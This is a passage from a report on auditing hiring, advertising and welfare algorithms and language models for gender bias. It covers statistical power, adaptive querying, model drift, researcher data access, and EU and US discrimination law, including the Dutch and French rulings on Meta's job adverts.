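| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

With 1,000 people of each sex, the auditor would detect a two-point gap only about one time in seven. Even if the women and men in that sample had equal rates, the data would be consistent with a true gap of up to 4.4 points in either direction. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the largest gap consistent with the data.

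Paired tests need far fewer cases than unpaired tests, because pairs in which both cases get the same answer add no noise. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, about 7% of pairs got different answers. At that rate, an auditor could detect a two-point gap with about 1,400 pairs, or 2,800 queries.

A larger sample doesn't help if the design hides the gap, for example by pooling two occupations with opposite gaps.

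### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Queries cost money, and companies often limit how many a customer can send. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using earlier answers to choose the next query. Their method estimates the gap in ranking quality between two groups. For a model that scores how likely it is that a biography belongs to a nurse, ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen nurse's biography scores higher than a randomly chosen non-nurse's. A model with a ranking quality of 0.90 for men and 0.86 for women has a gap of 0.04.

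The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and sends a small, balanced selection to the model. The auditor then trains two substitute models on the scores it returns. Both must roughly reproduce those scores, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two. Next, the auditor finds the texts that the substitutes score most differently, sends those to the real model and retrains the substitutes on the new scores. The range narrows with each round, and the auditor stops when it is narrow enough.

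Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. They tested both methods on a hate speech detector in which they had planted a large bias, and on biographies scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below the tolerance.

| Task | Tolerance | Adaptive queries | Stratified sampling |
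|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, planted gap of about 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech, planted gap of about 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies, gap of about 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies, gap of about 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving comes from the detector the researchers had made severely biased. On the commercial model the saving was about fivefold, which is still substantial. The looser tolerance is of little use there because it is larger than the gap, so an auditor could have met it by guessing that the gap was zero.

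The method also requires a pool of texts with known right answers, which auditors of hiring software rarely have. Hartmann and colleagues could measure their error because they knew the true gap. An auditor of an unfamiliar system has only the range between the two substitutes. In these experiments, substitutes imitated the real model reliably only after about 500 to 750 queries, so a narrow range after 144 queries deserves some caution.

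Searching adaptively for examples of bias is different from measuring a gap. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 invent everyday decisions and then make them while playing people of different genders, races or political views. In one scenario, the model set off an outdoor siren at the sight of a stranger more often when playing women than men. The researchers replaced scenarios that showed small differences, up to three times each, and ended with 506 cases from 804 combinations of activity and characteristic. They point out that this does not mean 63% of everyday decisions are biased. With four attempts at the usual significance threshold, luck alone could produce a significant result for up to 19% of combinations.

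### Audits of models that change

Even a large, careful audit describes a system only as it was when it was tested. This is a particular problem for employers who rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, because the provider decides when to change it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one audit over 13 months to see whether the results lasted.

Facchini gave each model a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, and asked it whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university changed. Facchini combined two genders, six origins and several names and universities into 216 profiles, and ran every profile through each model 25 times. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again five weeks later, making 248,400 queries in total.

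By September 2026, Google and Mistral had shut down their original models, and a hosting company had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Its overall pattern of preferences had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and the advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. However, none of the nine individual changes was significant in the strictest test, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern.

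GPT-4.1's preference for women rose from 0.18 to 0.22 standard deviations, which is not a significant change. Facchini warns that failing to detect a change is not evidence of stability. A further test ruled out a change of 0.20 but not one of 0.10, which would be more than half of the original gap.

Every model favoured women in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, but by very different amounts. The preference was 0.07 in the older Mistral model, 0.19 in the older DeepSeek model and 0.54 in the newer DeepSeek model. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 0.41 to 0.50 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so this rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

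A bias can also move to another part of the decision. The old DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among the founders who got money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

The providers' stated notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and the contracts guaranteed neither notice nor a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for models that were due six months under their own policies. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the answers would not have known. New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, longer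 than any of these notice periods.

Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, that users record it, and that any change to the model trigger a new audit. The results support these proposals. Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the preference for elite universities persisted even as individual models disappeared. That argument is less convincing for gender, because although all of Facchini's models favoured women, the oldest model in Gao and colleagues' hiring test favoured men. A class audit might establish the direction of a bias in recent models, but auditors would still need to measure its size in the model an employer uses.

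The study also has gaps. It covers one task, Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and the 2025 records don't show which version of the model produced the answers. An employer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this last problem, because the model changes only when the employer changes it.

### Terms of service and closed accounts

Most platforms' terms of service forbid the fake accounts and automated data collection that many audits depend on. In 2016, Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government because they feared that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made breaking such terms a crime. Two of them wanted to post fictitious job-seeker profiles and vacancies on employment websites to test for discrimination by race and sex.

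In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, DC concluded that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. It dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was therefore not criminal. The ruling made such audits safer, but it does not bind other courts, and platforms can still close researchers' accounts or sue the researchers for breach of contract.

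In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts. The researchers had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and information about how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook called this unauthorised scraping and cited its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that its order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By closing the accounts, Facebook also cut the researchers off from its official tools for studying adverts, without having to win a lawsuit.

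Platforms have also withdrawn some of those official tools. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A UK expert taskforce, in a report with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

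### Trade secrets and missing gender data

Companies also refuse access to protect trade secrets, and the law often supports them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* quotes a clause in California's consumer privacy law that lets companies leave trade secrets out of their risk assessments. Barcelona Activa could not see the matching rules of software that its staff used every day.

Giving auditors access to a model risks leaks, but a company can let them examine it without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock version of the model and data, and the company could then run those tests on the real ones, much as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

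Privacy law can also limit the data on gender that auditors need. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health but not to data on sex, though a company still needs a lawful reason to collect data on sex and may collect no more than it needs. Some employers therefore never ask people their sex, and others may be reluctant to give the data to an auditor.

New York City's audit rules bar auditors from using inferred gender, so anyone who did not state a gender is left out of the comparison, even if the software itself guesses their gender. This avoids the errors of guessing from first names, but it can exclude most of the people assessed, as it did with 75 million of Eightfold's records.

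### What the EU's Digital Services Act has opened

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data through two routes. Under one, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". These risks include harm to fundamental rights, so research on discrimination can qualify.

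The other route covers data that platforms don't publish, which could answer questions that outside tests can't. Researchers could ask LinkedIn for data on how members' reach changed after they edited their gender setting, or for the results of its internal checks for gender disparities. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but under the European Commission's rules researchers may also request data that the catalogues leave out.

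Before requesting data from a platform, researchers must consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator decides most requests because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened, 28 October 2025, and got its answer on 19 February 2026. The request failed five of seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or adequately shown that it was independent of commercial interests. Two of its members had earlier taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably does not fully explain the failure.

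By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had led to access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). That month, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By mid-September, regulators had still not approved any, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also described the data catalogues as superficial so far.

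Access to public data has been uneven too, because platforms disagree about what counts as public and run very different application processes. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

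Article 40 applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 10% of the EU's population uses them every month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, X and LinkedIn among the companies covered, and ChatGPT has been covered as a search engine since August 2026. The Article does not give researchers access to the records of an employer that screens résumés with a language model, even if the model comes from OpenAI. It also does not cover recruitment software such as TalentClue and pymetrics, banks' credit models, police face recognition or the welfare models in Rotterdam and Sweden. Journalists, who obtained the evidence in both welfare cases, could not use Article 40 to request non-public data even from a designated platform, because only researchers at academic institutions may apply.

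## How regulators and equality bodies weigh the evidence

A complainant who has no access to a platform's data can still win a discrimination case in the EU, because equality law puts part of the burden of proof on the operator. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, the EU law on equal treatment of women and men at work, the complainant must first establish facts from which a court or equality body may presume discrimination. The operator must then prove that it did not discriminate. An operator that can't prove this loses the case, even if nobody has found out how its system works.

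An operator accused of indirect discrimination can dispute that its system caused the disparity, for example by showing that an advertiser had targeted men. It can also accept the disparity and justify it by showing that the system serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that a means is necessary only if its benefit is in proportion to the harm and the same aim could not be achieved by less harmful means.

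### A rule made for opaque pay systems

The EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning to an opaque system in 1989. The Danish company Danfoss paid its staff individual supplements, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. Employees could not tell how Danfoss had calculated the supplements or which criterion caused the gap. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

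An outside auditor of a hiring algorithm is often in the same position as the claimant in the Danfoss pay case, because the auditor can show a gap in selection rates but can't trace it to an input. The pay gap at Danfoss could have had innocent explanations, such as differences in training or length of service. The court left that possibility open but required the employer, which kept the records, to produce the evidence.

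A company's secrecy alone may not be enough for a claimant to win a case. In 2012 the court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. She wanted to know whom it had hired instead and why. The court held that EU law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination.

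Reaching the first step can still be hard. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that even the organisation responsible may not know about it. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job doesn't know she has anything to complain about, so somebody else has to run a test or obtain the records.

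### How large a gap has to be

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice came closest to giving a figure in the 1999 Seymour-Smith case, which concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet it. It added that a smaller gap could be enough to indicate discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

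A complainant also has to choose an outcome that the law treats as a disadvantage. Weerts counts selection for a fraud check as a disadvantage in itself, because it raises the chance of a penalty even if none follows. On this view, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was wrong to argue that its model did not harm parents when it selected them for investigation without cause. A higher average risk score can also count as a disadvantage, even if it does not always take people over the cut-off.

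The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the size of the gap. Weerts imagines a CV-screening algorithm that selects 60% of men and 33% of women, an impact ratio of 0.55. The employer replies that the men had more experience, so the analyst compares applicants with similar experience.

| Experience | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
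| Much | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| All applicants | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

These figures are consistent if half of the men but only 6% of the women have much experience. Experience then explains most of the gap, but inexperienced women still do worse than inexperienced men. The employer would have to account for that difference and show that the job requires experience. If new staff learn the work in a month, adjusting for experience shows how the algorithm disadvantages women but doesn't justify it. Weerts therefore warns that no fairness metric can replace a court's judgement.

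### The Dutch ruling against Meta

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied the two-step proof to Facebook's job adverts in opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint against Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook adverts in Europe. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the Institute treated showing job adverts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta therefore had its own duty not to discriminate, regardless of the advertisers' duties.

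For the first step, the complainants relied on Global Witness's adverts, which Facebook had shown mostly to one sex without being asked to. The Institute accepted that this experiment established a presumption of indirect discrimination. The experiment lacked controls, but the complainants did not have to rule out all other explanations. Meta could check these far more easily because it knew how many women and men were available, what rival advertisers had bid and how likely its software estimated each person was to click.

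Meta did not overturn the presumption. The Institute noted in its ruling that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's data points, and had not refuted that this data point could promote stereotyping (quoted by Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains the mechanism that concerned the Institute. The algorithm learns from what users click on, so unless somebody monitors it, it can reinforce the stereotypes in their behaviour.

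Meta had publicly defended itself by saying that it does not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. Dotto reports that this restriction covers the US, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, including the Netherlands. The restriction prevents an employer from excluding women on purpose, but it does not address the result of Global Witness's experiment, in which the audiences were lopsided even though the advertiser had not selected by gender.

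The Institute held that Meta had a duty to investigate how much stereotyping its algorithm produced and to take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it had done so. Relevant evidence would have included figures on the gender make-up of the audiences for Dutch job adverts and a record of what staff did about the largest gaps. Meta was already using its Variance Reduction System in the US to correct the delivery of job adverts. That makes it harder to argue that nothing could be done in Europe, although the system also made adverts more expensive and reduced their reach.

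Meta had acknowledged that gender could be part of the algorithm. According to Weerts, an algorithm that uses gender as an input may discriminate directly, and direct discrimination is lawful only under a few specific exceptions. The Institute nevertheless found indirect discrimination, which an operator can justify on broader grounds. Meta's acknowledgement does not establish how often the algorithm used gender, or whether changing a user's recorded gender would have changed which adverts she saw.

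The ruling is therefore better evidence of Meta's responsibility than of what caused the skew. It establishes that Facebook's audiences were skewed enough to need an explanation and that Meta, which had the data, did not give an adequate one. It does not measure how much of the skew came from gender data, users' clicks or rival bids.

Operators can rebut a presumption of discrimination. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a student's complaint that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face because she was Black. Based on the general finding that face detection often works less well on darker skin, the Institute presumed indirect discrimination on grounds of race and gave her university, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a chance to rebut it. In its final ruling in 2023, it accepted the university's evidence, which included the software's logs of her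 exams, that the software had not put her at a disadvantage.

The opinion against Meta is not legally binding. Dotto reports that a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the complainants took the case further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told her that the opinion could also lead to a fine from the data protection regulator or an order to change the algorithm, but the Institute can impose neither.

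### The French decision

France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in decision 2025-182 on 10 October 2025. The complaint came from the same project, through the women's foundation Fondation des Femmes. The ombudsman's *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the decision without naming the platform, but the details match the Meta case. Women made up 94% of the audience for a childcare job advert, and men made up 85% of the audience for a pilot job advert.

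No single mix of men and women online could explain both audiences, as with the British adverts for mechanics and nursery nurses. Even if 70% of the available users were men, women would be only 0.41 times as likely as men to see the pilot advert, and men would be 0.03 times as likely as women to see the childcare advert.

The ombudsman also cited general studies of discrimination by algorithms. These make the accusation more plausible, but the test adverts are much better evidence about this platform. According to the decision, both sexes lose opportunities because each is less likely to see adverts for jobs done mostly by the other. Women may lose more if the male-dominated jobs are better paid. French law defines indirect discrimination as a neutral practice *liable* to cause a particular disadvantage, so the complainants did not need to find a woman who had missed out on a job.

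The ombudsman gave the platform three months to take measures to prevent discrimination in its delivery of job adverts. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision on 4 November. The ombudsman's annual report, published in April 2026, ends its account of the case with the recommendation and mentions no change by the platform.

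Like the Dutch opinion, the French decision is not binding. The Défenseur des droits can obtain information from private companies, recommend changes and submit observations to a court. If a company ignores a recommendation, the ombudsman can formally instruct it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a special report naming it. These powers can put pressure on a company, but only a court could issue a binding judgment.

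In a 2025 case about another platform, a French website that pays people for small online tasks, the ombudsman asked a research team to analyse the algorithms. The team found opaque certification and rating systems that could make workers lose points and therefore income. The case concerned nationality, residence and economic vulnerability, not gender, but a similar investigation of Facebook's adverts could provide evidence about causes that was unavailable to Global Witness.

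### Responsibility for users' clicks

A platform can object that the two-step proof holds it responsible for other people's behaviour. If women click on mechanic adverts less often than men do, an algorithm that predicts clicks accurately will show those adverts to fewer women. The platform can argue that it applies the same rule to everyone and that users may prefer adverts that interest them. On this view, an equality body that presumes discrimination from the resulting audience is punishing the platform for an existing difference.

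This objection is correct that a skewed audience does not prove the operator is prejudiced. But the operator chooses what its system optimises, and the earlier example of the garage's advert showed how that choice can exclude women altogether. With the same click rates, 3% for men and 2% for women, giving all 10,000 views to men would bring the advertiser 300 clicks, 50 more than splitting the views equally between men and women.

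| Views given to men | Views given to women | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 275 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 300 |

Showing the advert only to men gets the advertiser 50 more clicks than an even split, an increase of 20%. Whether that gain justifies hiding a job from every woman is a question of proportionality, and the users did not make that decision. The platform could have set a minimum share for each sex or shown the advert more widely. An employer might also care more about good applications than about clicks.

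Weerts uses a well-known example to show how much it matters what an algorithm is built to predict. A US healthcare algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It gave patients of colour lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because the health system spent less on them. Predicting chronic illness instead made the scores less skewed. The example concerns race, but a job platform that predicts clicks as a stand-in for suitability makes a similar choice.

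The Dutch Institute had already dealt with bias learned from users in a 2023 case about the dating app Breeze. The company asked whether it could adjust its matching algorithm, which it suspected of disadvantaging people with a darker skin colour or a non-Dutch background. The Institute replied that Breeze was allowed to change the algorithm and was obliged to prevent discrimination. A platform can control whether its software repeats some users' preferences for everyone else, even though it may have little control over whom those users like.

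The burden on operators would be unfair if any small or selective test could trigger it. A campaign group that ran 100 adverts and submitted only the two most lopsided results could make an ordinary system look suspicious. An equality body can reduce this risk by asking for every result and checking whether chance could explain the gap. Smaller companies may also lack the staff to analyse their own systems. Neither concern applies much to Meta, which had extensive data and faced a pattern found in several countries. Neither decision imposed a fine, so calling them punishments would overstate what happened.

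### Proving disparate impact in the US

The US doctrine of disparate impact influenced EU law on indirect discrimination, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), but US law requires more proof at the start. Under Title VII, a worker must prove that a particular employment practice *causes* a disparate impact, usually with statistics on the people subjected to it. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

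The requirement to identify a particular practice is hard to meet when a hiring process combines software and people. In Barcelona, for example, the records could not show whether TalentClue's ranking or the agency's staff had caused the gaps in shortlisting. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if the worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer may then have to defend the combined result.

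It is easier to look for a less discriminatory alternative to software than to a manager's judgement, because a developer can train several models on the same data and compare them. If two models predict job performance equally well, but one has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women and the other 0.92, an employer that knows this will struggle to defend using the first. An outsider could seldom find the second model, because they would need the training data and a measure of job performance.

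The American system partly makes up for its heavier initial burden through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents and data from the other. A worker whose complaint survives the early motions may be able to obtain the company's records and use them to prove the case. In Europe, a company that discloses too little risks losing because it cannot rebut the presumption of discrimination.

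Federal agencies used to help collect this evidence, but President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, told them to give low priority to disparate impact enforcement. The EEOC, which can investigate an employer before any lawsuit begins, then moved to close its pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue under Title VII because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and state laws also remain in force. But workers now have to do more of the expensive statistical work without the EEOC. The Justice Department also disputes the basis of the federal guidelines.

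### What Mobley v. Workday adds

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, shows how an applicant may bring a claim against the company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His claims concern race, age and disability, not gender, so the case is not evidence that Workday's software treats women and men differently.

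Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the selection to its software. Mobley had no access to the algorithm, but at this stage he only needed to make automated rejection plausible, and he could point to details such as a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The reasoning could also help women, because his race claim relies on Title VII, which prohibits sex discrimination too.

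In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. It later ordered Workday to identify customers that had used certain screening features. No rejected applicant could compile that list alone, and without it nobody could work out which decisions to compare. Neither order found that the software had discriminated. To show that, the applicants would need data on how the software treated people of different ages in the same selection process.

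### Records under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act would create some of this evidence before anybody complains. It classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications, evaluate candidates or place targeted job adverts. Suppliers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also prepare technical documentation that covers potentially discriminatory impacts and includes dated, signed test reports. The systems must generate logs automatically, and employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

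An equality body could use the test reports to find out whether a supplier had compared results for women and men, and what the supplier knew when it sold the system. The logs could help connect a particular output with a later decision. The Act also allows bodies that protect fundamental rights to request this documentation, and to request technical testing if the documents are not enough. A complainant who has established a presumption of discrimination could then ask why a company had not produced its own test results.

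The Act does not require suppliers to publish these records or to meet a minimum impact ratio. Some cases take years, so an employer that keeps logs for only six months may have deleted them by the time a complaint is heard. It is unclear whether a general advertising algorithm such as Meta's counts as a recruitment system just because employers use it to advertise jobs.

The Act's duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. Even then, systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Until the duties apply, an equality body checking how a hiring system treats women cannot assume that the supplier has made the test reports the Act will require. It can still use the two-step proof, under which a company that never tested its system may have nothing to offer in its defence.
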